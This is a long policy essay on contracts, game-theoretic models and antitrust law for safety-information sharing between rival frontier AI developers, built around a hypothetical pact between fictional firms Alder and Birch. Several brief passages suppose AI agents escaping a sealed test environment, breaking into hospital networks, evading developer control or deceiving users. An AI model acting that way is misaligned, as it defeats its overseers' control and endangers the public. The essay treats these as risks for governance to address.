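| Who is bound | Six members, to an unknown extent | Anthropic and OpenAI, for one round | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four organisations | Six companies, "morally" |
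| What must be shared, and when | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, voluntarily and with no published deadline | Access to public models, with results published on the same day | Access like that of Anthropic's risk teams, on a continuing basis | Agreed models, records and staff, for a set period in the pilots of Transluce and Apollo | Nothing with each other, and no dates |
| Joint review | None published | None, since each ran its own tests | METR reviews and Anthropic may redact | Evaluators review and OpenAI controls access | Regular meetings about standards |
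| Escalation of disputes | None published | None published | METR can dispute redactions in public | For Transluce, up to a board committee | To each company's own board committee |
| What a court could enforce | Probably confidentiality | Probably nothing further | Probably confidentiality, and perhaps access | Probably confidentiality, and perhaps access | Nothing under the accord itself |
| Left to trust | Whether a member reports dangers in its own models | Whether each tested fairly | Whether Anthropic keeps the access open | Whether OpenAI shows what matters | Almost everything |
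| Public text | No, only summaries | Results, but not the terms | Summary | Summaries from both sides | Yes |

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce comes closest to a braided contract. It specifies what Transluce can see and for how long, provides a route for disputes, and leaves the findings open. They plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the access is supposed to grow with experience, as the theory recommends. But the duties run mostly in one direction, and Transluce and OpenAI aren't making anything together. OpenAI could replace Transluce fairly easily, since several other organisations already do similar work, and Transluce has no payment to lose. Switching costs would therefore do little to deter either of them, and nearly all the deterrence would have to come from publicity.

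The Forum has the right parties for a braided contract, because its members compete with each other and know things that the others need. The public part of its agreement is a list of topics and a statement that sharing is voluntary. If the private text contains deadlines, a committee with members from each company or a way to settle disputes, it might already be a braided contract, but I see no sign of these in the Forum's own descriptions. The joint tests were a brief exchange between competitors. I would call the accord and the Dumfries House Principles bare pledges, though the accord's list of controls would make a reasonable first draft of a contract's duties.

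No published agreement requires one frontier developer to tell another, by a set date, what it has found in its own models. If the companies have accepted binding terms at all, they have so far done so only with evaluators that don't compete with them.

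## Whether shared information would build trust between rival AI developers

Suppose two frontier developers agreed to send each other quarterly reports on what they had found in their own models, and set up a joint committee to read the reports and settle disputes. If the theory of braiding applied to them, each would learn how the other behaves under pressure, and each quarter both would have more to lose by ending the arrangement. After a year or two they would hardly need the legal terms. But Gilson and colleagues built the theory on companies that wanted something from each other, such as a drug or a circuit board, whereas frontier developers mostly want each other's customers.

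### What each side brings

In the 1999 alliance between Warner-Lambert and Ligand, each company had something the other lacked. Ligand had its own technology for finding compounds that act through the body's estrogen receptors. Warner-Lambert had a library of compounds to screen and the money to take a drug through clinical trials. It paid for most of the research and promised Ligand further payments at each milestone and royalties on any resulting drug. It also bought about 7% of Ligand's shares, so it would gain a little from any success Ligand had.

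Two frontier developers can each train and sell a model without the other's help. A safety pact between them wouldn't produce anything to sell. It might reduce accidents, but a company would get much of that benefit even if it contributed nothing. If one developer warns another about a dangerous fault in its agents, the second company's customers are safer, while the first gets only a somewhat lower chance that a competitor's accident will damage the whole industry.

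AI developers know different things about danger because each sees the attacks on its own systems and the misbehaviour of its own agents. An attacker who fails against one company can try the next, so a rival's list of attacks is worth having. But the exchange has to be worth more to each company than what it could gain by abusing it.

### A partner nobody chose

After choosing Ligand, Warner-Lambert had fifteen months to evaluate it before deciding whether to continue for another three years. If Ligand had disappointed it, Warner-Lambert could have looked for another laboratory, though switching would have been expensive.

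A developer can't replace its rivals. If OpenAI broke its word to Anthropic, Anthropic couldn't swap it for a more honest competitor, and OpenAI would still be selling models. If they stopped cooperating, each company would lose only the exchange itself. That loss would grow somewhat with time, as the two learned to run comparable tests and their safety staff got to know each other. But it can't exceed the value of the other company's reports, which are worth less if most incidents become public anyway.

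Gilson and colleagues expect switching costs to rise as a technology race intensifies, because a company that starts again with a new partner loses time it can't spare. This makes sense for a drug company that is racing other drug companies with Ligand's help, but when the partner is also the competitor, a closer race mainly makes cheating more tempting.

The drug contract also penalized leaving in ways that AI developers could hardly copy. Warner-Lambert could drop the project with little direct penalty, but it then had to stay out of that field of research for a set period. If it left later and soon took a joint compound towards human trials on its own, it owed Ligand royalties. A frontier developer is unlikely to promise that it will stop building models for a year if it leaves a safety pact.

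Companies that expect to compete in the same market for years have more reason to keep their promises than companies that may never deal with each other again. How much more depends on how fast the technology advances. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress could make the situation resemble a game played only once. A company that expects to be far ahead in a year has little to fear from a rival's retaliation.

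### What a rival's silence means

Warner-Lambert and Ligand had to report every month on the structures and compounds they were studying, and each had to keep records that the other could inspect. Most compounds fail, so even in a month without progress, an honest laboratory could show a list of failures.

A developer whose only duty is to warn of incidents may honestly have nothing to say, and its rival can't easily tell this from concealment. Suppose an honest developer has a serious incident to report in one quarter out of ten, a dishonest one never reports anything, and you initially think your rival is as likely to be honest as not. The chance that it is honest falls only to 47% after one silent quarter and to about 40% after a year of silence. You have learned very little in that year, although the theory relies on each partner learning what the other is like in the first year.

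Reports on the safety work itself would be much more informative. Suppose both developers must show each quarter which tests they ran and which agent records they reviewed. An honest developer can always do this, and a dishonest one can fake it convincingly half the time. If you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that your rival is honest, one good report raises that to 67%, and four raise it to 94%. These figures depend on how hard the records are to fake, and outside evaluators like those now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could make faking harder.

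Without such reports, competitors are mostly guessing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of games in which players act out an AI race, concludes that anyone with only public information probably has a limited or mistaken picture of what is going on.

### When each report makes cheating more tempting

In the earlier example of a drug company and its laboratory, the gain from cheating stayed at 5, the expected legal sanction was 6, and the switching cost rose by 2 with every quarterly review. Suppose that each report between two AI developers also contains something that helps a competitor, so that the gain from cheating rises by 2.5 a quarter. A developer might cheat by using the other's findings to improve its own next model while leaving anything useful out of the reports it sends back.

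| Stage | Expected sanction + cost of a break-up | Gain from cheating | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 | No |
| After one quarter | 6 + 2 = 8 | 7.5 | No |
| After two quarters | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | It breaks even |
| After three quarters | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12.5 | Yes |

The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption that the gain from cheating grows faster than the loss from a break-up. Here the gain grows by 0.5 more than the loss each quarter, which uses up the initial margin of 1 in two quarters. If the gain rose by 1.5 a quarter, the margin would widen and cooperation would become more secure over time. The example may also overstate the developers' incentive to cooperate, because it assumes that their loss from a break-up grows as quickly as the drug company's. If their loss stayed at zero, cheating would become worthwhile after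 a single quarter.

A heavier sanction only delays the point at which cheating becomes profitable. With an expected sanction of 8 instead of 6, cheating stays unprofitable for five quarters and breaks even in the sixth, when both sides of the comparison equal 20.

The companies have more control over the gain, because they decide what goes into the reports. A list of jailbreaks helps a competitor block attacks but doesn't help it train a better model. A report that a model has learned to break into computer networks is riskier to share, because a competitor might work out which kind of training produced the skill. Waiting a few months before sharing such details would make them less useful to a competitor, but also less useful as a warning.

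Reports can also change how hard the companies race, even if neither copies anything. Askell and colleagues expect companies at the front to take more risks when a competitor is close behind. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model countries racing to use a dangerous new military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. They explain that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up.

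If companies behave in the same way, a truthful report could slow a race between two developers who had overestimated each other, or speed up a race between two who learn they are almost level. They can't know which will happen until they exchange reports. They can hardly avoid revealing how capable their models are, because the results of tests for dangerous capabilities also give a rough idea of how good a model is.

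### No last stage

Warner-Lambert and Ligand knew their joint work would end with the research phase, when the committee stopped. After that, Warner-Lambert alone would decide which drugs to develop, on royalty terms already fixed in the contract. If Warner-Lambert abandoned a promising compound, perhaps to press Ligand for better terms, Ligand could develop it instead. But Ligand lost this right if Warner-Lambert was selling the compound for another use or had a competing product. So even in a drug alliance, this protection did not apply when the partners' products would compete.

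AI developers may never reach a point where uncertainty falls enough for them to switch to terms that a court can easily apply. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be an endless race to stay ahead. That would help cooperation in one way, since companies that can't identify a last round can't plan to cheat in it.

One way to create an end stage is for companies to promise in advance that the winner will share its profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines this idea with a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, in which several companies choose how careful to be and the one with the highest score wins. A company's expected payoff in this model is

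chance of avoiding disaster × [1/n + (n − 1)/n × (1 − e)]

Here n is the number of companies, and e is the share of the prize a company misses out on if a rival wins. Suppose there are two companies and the loser gets nothing, so e is 1. Raising the chance of avoiding disaster by ten percentage points is then worth 5% of the prize to each company. If the winner shares enough to lower e to 0.25, the same improvement is worth 8.75%. Sharing the proceeds therefore makes safety more valuable to both companies, as long as each believes the winner will pay.

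In 2018 OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. But OpenAI itself would judge whether its rival was safety-conscious enough, and would have a great deal of money at stake in the answer. Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar problem with the definition of AGI.

### What rivals gain from each other's safety

Rival developers still have reasons to cooperate. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, believe that many AI companies would rather build safer systems, but that competition could push them to invest too little in safety. Cooperation, as they use the word, means that each company takes adequate precautions while continuing to compete. They identify five conditions that make it more likely:

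- High trust: each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: all of them gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by cheating the ones that cooperate.
- Shared downside: all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a shorter account of the paper, gives the example of a company that makes USB connectors, which gains little by ignoring the standard because its connectors won't work with most devices. It uses nuclear power as an example of shared downside. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies created and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry.

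INPO is an encouraging precedent, since its members accept inspections and tell each other what went wrong. But Askell and colleagues say it has done better than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions. The American electricity companies that set it up also mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost little by admitting faults to one another.

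It is unclear how much of the damage from one AI developer's accident its rivals would share. A disaster could bring strict new laws for all of them, but some of the cost stays with the company at fault, as with California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Whether rivals share the damage matters a lot in formal models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race between companies that lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. The winner's unsafe choices raise the chance that it loses everything, but its disaster does not hurt the other company. Warning a rival in such a race would be purely generous, but it would be partly self-interested if a disaster at one company hurt both.

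Developers can share some safety methods without giving up much competitive advantage. A test that catches a model deceiving its users, for example, doesn't make anyone's model more capable. Other methods are harder to share because they also improve the product. A better way of training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Askell and colleagues think that companies can build trust by being open about what they intend and what they do, which is close to the idea behind braiding. They also acknowledge that their analysis assumes each company understands what the other is doing, when in reality it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. They cite Chassang, whose example is a manager who can't tell at first whether a failed repair was bad luck or a pretence.

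*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises models that treat knowledge as a single quantity one developer can pass to another, because evidence is useful only with a framework for interpreting it. Two developers who measure the same danger with different tests will have trouble learning from each other's scores, so they would do better to compare methods before exchanging results.

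### Models in which sharing or promises help

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, presents a model in which sharing technology can prevent a race altogether. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while they give up nuclear weapons. In the model, two countries, one of them ahead in AI, each decide in every period whether to pay for research, which may bring a small discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. The first to reach an unknown threshold wins a large and lasting advantage.

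Stafford and Trager find that the leader and the laggard in a technology race can sometimes strike a deal. The laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

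The deal may work only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. In one numerical example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of catching up. At three or more, the leader prefers to race because it no longer sees the laggard as much of a threat. The leader also can't just pay the laggard to stay out, because the laggard knows the payments would stop once the leader was far enough ahead. Shared technology, by contrast, keeps the laggard strong enough to start racing again.

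The leader in this model keeps its word because the laggard could still leave. That is almost the opposite of how braiding is supposed to work, where partners keep their word because leaving becomes more and more costly. The model also assumes that the laggard will give up the biggest prize. OpenAI offered to do that in 2018, but only for a safety-conscious project that was already close to AGI. With a third competitor in the race, a deal between two would accomplish much less.

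Two other features of the model are more useful to companies. The leader shares only older discoveries, so sharing doesn't help the laggard close the gap, and the deal can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would require hiring and equipment that a rival would probably notice, and that a leader who hides a discovery can't easily earn money from it. The second argument is weaker for today's developers, which can use an unreleased model in their own research.

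*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises instead of shared technology. In its model, two companies race to a large prize, and unsafe work is cheaper and faster. The companies can agree beforehand to work safely. If a company signs and then breaks the promise, the other company or an institution slows it down. Companies that refuse to sign can take risks without punishment.

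Han and colleagues find that punishing only companies that sign an agreement and then cheat works better than punishing every risk-taker. When the risk is moderate, the most successful companies work safely if the other company signs, take risks if it doesn't, and punish a partner that cheats. A company that openly refuses to sign can't exploit them, and one that signs in bad faith loses its speed. Some cheaters survive when punishment hurts the punisher as much as the cheater.

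The model generously assumes that companies can see whether a partner has worked unsafely, which real developers find difficult. It also assumes that a disaster destroys only the earnings of the company that took the risk. As a result, if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, in the model it is better for everyone whenever the chance of disaster is below one in three, the point at which 1.5 times the chance of success equals 1. That would be a strange conclusion about a technology whose accidents can hurt the public.

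Stafford and Trager object to an earlier model in the same line of work because its players don't choose strategically. The players copy whoever is doing well, which gradually changes the population. Han and colleagues use a population of 100 such players. Their model is hard to apply to a handful of companies that plan years ahead and may have only one chance to get it right.

The promise in Han and colleagues' model is also to work safely, whereas a braided contract would enforce only the duty to report and leave safe conduct to trust. They consider sanctions essential, so their model supports binding safety standards more than braiding. They think ordinary contracts could enforce promises to work safely, but expect that profit-sharing by the winner would need much more legal infrastructure.

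The 2024 study of simulation games found that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete, though such games partly reflect what their designers and players already believe. Theft of model weights and research secrets was also among the most common events in the games. A pact that puts copies of sensitive reports at several companies would give thieves more places to steal them from.

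### Promises that need different amounts of trust

Developers could promise each other many things under the heading of safety, and some need much more trust than others. Askell and colleagues provide a simple way to compare them. Let p be the chance that your rival keeps its promise. You should keep yours if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is what you get if both of you keep the promise, b if only you keep it, c if only your rival keeps it, and d if neither does. The table applies this to three promises. The payoffs are made up, and only the differences between the rows matter.

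| Promise | Both keep it (a) | Only you keep it (b) | Only your rival keeps it (c) | Neither keeps it (d) | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods for testing models | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 | More than 25% |
| Warn each other of incidents | 10 | 3 | 8 | 6 | More than 60% |
| Slow down development | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 | More than 86% |

A company that shares its testing methods and gets nothing back loses little, because its own tests still work and its rival's models may become safer. Two developers who each see only a 50% chance that the other will reciprocate could reasonably start by sharing these methods, and they would learn something about each other.

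Warnings require more trust because a company has to admit its own failures. If only one company does this, it looks careless by comparison, and its rival can show the report to a customer. The duty to review and report records, which makes silence informative, would help both by raising p. Strict limits on how the other company may use a warning would help by raising b. If b rose from 3 to 5 in the second row, the trust needed would fall from 60% to about 33%.

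Slowing down demands much more trust. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and its place at the front, and it may not get them back after discovering that its rival kept going. If the value of getting ahead (c) exceeds the value of mutual restraint (a), no amount of trust is enough in a single round, and only the prospect of future retaliation can sustain the agreement.

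Exchanging reports could help build trust by showing each company whether the other had really slowed down. But the companies would need to see each other's training runs and computing use, which are among the things they most want to keep from a competitor. Even if the two trusted each other completely, they would have to worry about a third company that hadn't signed the contract.

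## Which duties in an AI safety pact a court could enforce

Two developers who don't trust each other enough to slow down together could still sign a contract about smaller promises. The table describes a hypothetical pact, modeled on the drug agreements, between two fictional frontier developers, Alder and Birch. It is only an illustration for testing what a court could do with each duty.

| Duty | Term in the illustrative pact |
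|---|---|
| Test summaries | On the first working day of each quarter, each company sends the other a summary of the safety tests it ran and the agent records it reviewed |
| Joint review | Within 30 days, three safety staff from each company go through the summaries together and keep minutes |
| Incident notice | Each company gives provisional notice within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident, and a fuller account within 30 days |
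| Escalation | Disputes go to the two heads of safety and, after 14 days, to the two chief executives |
| Use of shared information | Each company may use it to find and fix dangers, but not commercially, and this limit lasts for three years after the pact ends |
| Exit | Either company may leave on 90 days' notice |

Neither company promises that its models are safe or that it will hold back a model that worries the other. Deciding whether a model was safe enough would be at least as hard for a judge as deciding whether OpenAI had built AGI.

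### A report that never arrives

Suppose Alder sends no summary in April. Birch can prove the breach by producing the contract and showing that no summary arrived. It could claim the value of the missing summary, but nobody can price that reliably, so it would probably recover only what it had spent on its side of the exchange, perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars.

Birch would do better to ask for an order that Alder send the summary. American judges usually order a party to perform only when money wouldn't compensate for the loss. Birch has a fairly strong case, because it can't buy Alder's test results anywhere else. A judge could also easily check whether Alder had obeyed.

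A court's judgment may come too late to be useful. Emisphere waited 17 months for a judgment after ending its contracts with Lilly, and in that time Alder might replace the models in question more than once. The companies could instead agree that an arbitrator will rule within 30 days, and ask a court to enforce the ruling if Alder ignores it.

A missing incident notice is harder to deal with because Birch may not know about the incident. If it learns of the incident months later from a newspaper, the dispute will be about when Alder found out, as with OpenAI and the Medicare portal. Alder's internal messages would probably settle that, but Birch can get them only through someone with the power to compel evidence.

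### A report with nothing in it

In July, Alder sends two pages on time, reporting that it ran its usual tests and found nothing of concern. If the contract requires only "a summary of safety testing", a lawyer would probably conclude that Alder has complied.

The companies can prevent this by agreeing on a form. It might have boxes for the version of each model, the name and date of each test, the scores, the number of agent records reviewed, and any planned tests the company skipped. An arbitrator can see a blank box and order Alder to fill it in.

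Even with a form, Alder could run twelve tests and report only ten. Birch would need Alder's records to prove this, and Alder won't want to show them to a competitor. An independent evaluator with access to both companies, as METR has to Anthropic and OpenAI, could check the records and tell Birch only whether they match the summary. Both companies would have to permit this in their agreements with the evaluator.

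The pact could also require Alder's head of safety to sign a statement that the summary is complete. A deliberate omission might then support a claim for fraud as well as breach. But a head of safety who risks a fraud case will ask a lawyer to read every summary before it goes out, and the summaries will get blander.

### A finding that reaches the product team

In October, Birch reports that one of its training methods taught its agents to break out of a sealed test environment. The method gives agents long tasks and very little supervision. Alder's product team notices that the same method would make agents better at ordinary office work, adopts it, and releases a new agent two months early.

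Courts are used to punishing this kind of breach, as in Emisphere's case against Lilly. But Birch has to show that the idea came from its report. Alder will reply that its own researchers had already thought of it, which is plausible, because researchers at rival companies read the same papers and often change employers. An idea about training is also much harder to trace than the Emisphere chemicals that appeared in Lilly's patent application. The companies could improve the evidence by logging everyone who opens a report and keeping those people off product teams for a few months.

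If Birch can prove misuse, it also has a claim outside the contract, under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act lets the owner of a secret recover its own losses and any further gain the wrongdoer made, and a judge can add up to twice that amount if the misuse was wilful. The award then depends on what Alder earned, not on what Birch spent. But the Act protects only information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect, and a company that makes the same discovery independently does not violate it.

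Safety findings also make "commercial" hard to define. Birch wanted Alder to change its training in response to the report, but if that makes Alder's agents more reliable, they will sell better. The pact would have to list the uses it allows, such as testing for the reported fault or removing it, and accept that some of them will also improve the product.

### Penalties large enough to matter

Suppose Alder gains $50 million from the early release, Birch has spent $1 million on the pact, and Birch has a 50% chance of proving misuse. If a court awards only reliance damages, which repay Birch's spending, Alder expects to pay $500,000, or 1% of its gain. At those odds, damages alone would deter Alder only if they exceeded $100 million. The prospect of ending the pact adds little deterrence between rivals.

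The companies could write a large sum for breaches into the contract. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is difficult to measure, but not if it is a penalty. A large sum for misuse might be enforceable, since Birch could lose a lot of sales to the new agent, but a sum of that size for a late summary almost certainly wouldn't be. A small fixed sum for lateness might fail as the Haifa fine did, so the companies could copy the French city and use a charge that rises every day, with expulsion from the pact as a last resort.

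A company can terminate the pact without going to court, which fits the theory well, but termination is a weak remedy here because Alder may be glad to leave if it has just received a valuable report. The limit on using shared information therefore has to outlast the pact, and a company that gives notice should have to keep sharing its reports until the 90 days are over. Termination also ends Birch's warnings to Alder, which may hurt Alder's customers more than Alder.

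An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is the most powerful remedy. An order to stop selling the new agent for two months would take away roughly what Alder had gained, without the court having to calculate it. But judges consider the effect on the public and may hesitate to withdraw a product that many people already use.

The threat of an injunction would also let Birch disrupt a rival's launch with a weak accusation. Alder could protect itself by reading as few of Birch's reports as possible, since it can't misuse what it hasn't opened. Heavy penalties for misuse make it safer to write a report but riskier to receive one, and the pact needs people to do both.

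A frank notice to Birch would also be useful evidence against Alder in other people's lawsuits, because a state or an injured customer suing a company can usually demand its documents. California's case against OpenAI makes this a practical concern. No clause between Alder and Birch can prevent such demands, so the risk that someone else will read the notice may affect Alder's candour more than the pact's own penalties do.

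### People who aren't in the contract

If Alder hides a fault that lets its agents break into hospital networks, and one of them does, Birch loses almost nothing and has little reason to sue. The hospitals lose a great deal, but they didn't sign the pact. American courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties intended to benefit them, and the companies' lawyers would almost certainly state in the pact that the companies had no such intent.

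Alder and Birch could agree to send each incident notice to a government agency as well, or to pay any agreed sums into a fund for safety research. This would make the pact more useful to the public, but it wouldn't compensate the hospitals.

New statutes could let a judge rule on danger itself, which the pact leaves to trust. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report on a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain disasters would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The disaster would have to involve more than $1 billion in damages or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the risk would have to come from a biological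 weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Many serious faults would fall below that threshold.

A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. In September it was waiting for a hearing in a House committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Either bill would give the public a protection that doesn't depend on one AI company choosing to sue another.

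### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law applies to the pact even if no one breaks it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide customers, as illegal per se, which means they won't consider any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

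Felstead (2025) concludes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that most safety cooperation would probably survive the rule of reason. The table applies his analysis and lawyers' later advice to Alder and Birch.

| What Alder and Birch do | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks, vulnerabilities and incidents | Low |
| Agree on test methods and run tests together | Low |
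| Share test results for unreleased models | Moderate, because the results may reveal what is coming and when |
| Share release dates, prices or training budgets | High |
| Agree to delay a model | Very high |
| Delay a model, each by its own decision | Low |
| Delay a model because a law requires it | None |

Antitrust officials have been fairly reassuring about warnings and tests. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. In 2014, the department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Most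 of the pact's incident notices would closely resemble that kind of sharing.

Congress has also protected some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, which can include testing and exchanges of research information. If the companies notify the government, they can limit a successful plaintiff to its actual losses instead of three times that amount. Felstead points out that this protection applies to companies making or performing a contract. A signed pact may therefore be safer than an informal understanding to do the same things. Gilson and colleagues didn't need to consider this reason for the formal part of a braided contract.

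The Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict what the partners sell. Courts have long regarded an agreement between rivals to produce less as one of the plainest restraints of trade, and a joint pause looks a lot like such an agreement. A good motive may not make the pause legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that decision as a reason to doubt that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition.

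A joint pause might survive an antitrust challenge. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar or when competitors must cooperate for a product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. Felstead thinks developers would have a better argument if an independent auditor, using objective tests, triggered the pause. But each company would still be promising to stop work because of a fault in the other's model. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* instead recommends agreements in which companies invest jointly in safety research and each sets its own timetable.

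### Why an unenforced promise can still be illegal

Developers can keep the important promise out of contract disputes by relying on trust, but competition law still applies to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements whether or not a court would enforce them. Executives of competing companies who shake hands on a price have broken the law, even though no court would hold them to it.

So Alder and Birch can't safely have even an unwritten understanding that each will delay a model the other finds dangerous, and they can't easily punish a breach of one. If Birch stopped sending reports because Alder had released a model too soon, a plaintiff could present the retaliation as evidence of a secret agreement. Birch may retaliate when Alder's reports are late or empty, but the theory of braided contracts relies on informal enforcement mostly for promises about results.

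The contract referee mechanism needs similar limits. The joint committee can decide by unanimous vote which tests to use and whether a summary is complete, but it shouldn't vote on whether to release a model. When a dispute reaches the two chief executives, they will need an agenda and probably a competition lawyer present, which will make it harder for them to speak freely and learn about each other.

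Alder can still read Birch's report, become worried and delay its own model. An independent decision isn't an agreement, and courts have held that similar behaviour by rivals doesn't prove one by itself. But if both companies pause a week after a joint review, they should expect questions about what they said there.

### Exemptions, guidance and the European Union

Felstead proposes several reforms, which he restates more briefly in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Congress could amend the research Act to permit pauses in response to a specific danger, if they are transparent, time-limited and open to review. It could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted exchanges of cyber threat information from competition law. A draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, from the Law Reform Institute, would create a similar exemption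 for information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. As worded, the draft would protect Alder's and Birch's reports but probably not an agreement to delay.

He also suggests new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, which withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024. The old guidelines gave frontier developers little reassurance because their "safety zones" covered only collaborators whose combined market share was at most 20%, or research collaborations that had at least three independent rivals.

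In September 2026 Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. According to the Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one to talk about safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules behind a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

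The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Lehane is probably right that a pact like Alder and Birch's needs no waiver for its warnings and joint tests. But a coordinated slowdown probably needs either a waiver or a law requiring the slowdown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow such a slowdown.

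Senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane 2026) backed a separate bill to protect collaboration on AI security risks. But the November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January, and on 1 December it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets will have to be reintroduced.

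Guidance is more likely than an exemption, and most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred it. The two agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and were still working on the guidelines in July. In the meantime, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July, then withdrew one from 1987 four weeks later (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*).

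A letter also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who can still sue. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia have opposed special treatment for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. Alder and Birch would still be wise to ask for a letter about the reporting duties, since the department's approval would carry some weight with a judge.

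European law draws a similar line between research and restrictions on output. The EU exempts some joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, but the exemption generally doesn't cover agreements to limit output. Without the exemption, companies have to show that the benefits outweigh the harm and that consumers get a fair share of them. The EU may be stricter about exchanges of information. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a European Commission official, speaking about pricing software in March, said the Commission can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Alder and Birch would need separate European advice before sharing results for unreleased models.

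### What the companies would have to leave out

Some information shouldn't go into the reports even if competition law allows it. Like Pharmacopeia and Anthropic, Alder and Birch would keep their core technology to themselves. They would probably exclude model weights, training methods, customer data and release plans. But Birch's most useful warning was about a training method. Birch could report that its agents had learned to escape and describe how to test for this. It could withhold the training details unless Alder found the same fault.

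A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until both companies have fixed the problem, which limits how widely it can safely be shared. The companies could let only a few named people read such reports, on a system that prevents copying, but this would slow down the engineers who have to make the repair.

Holland & Knight adds export controls to the list of legal risks. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even inside the United States. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the person at Alder best able to understand one of Birch's warnings might not be allowed to read it.
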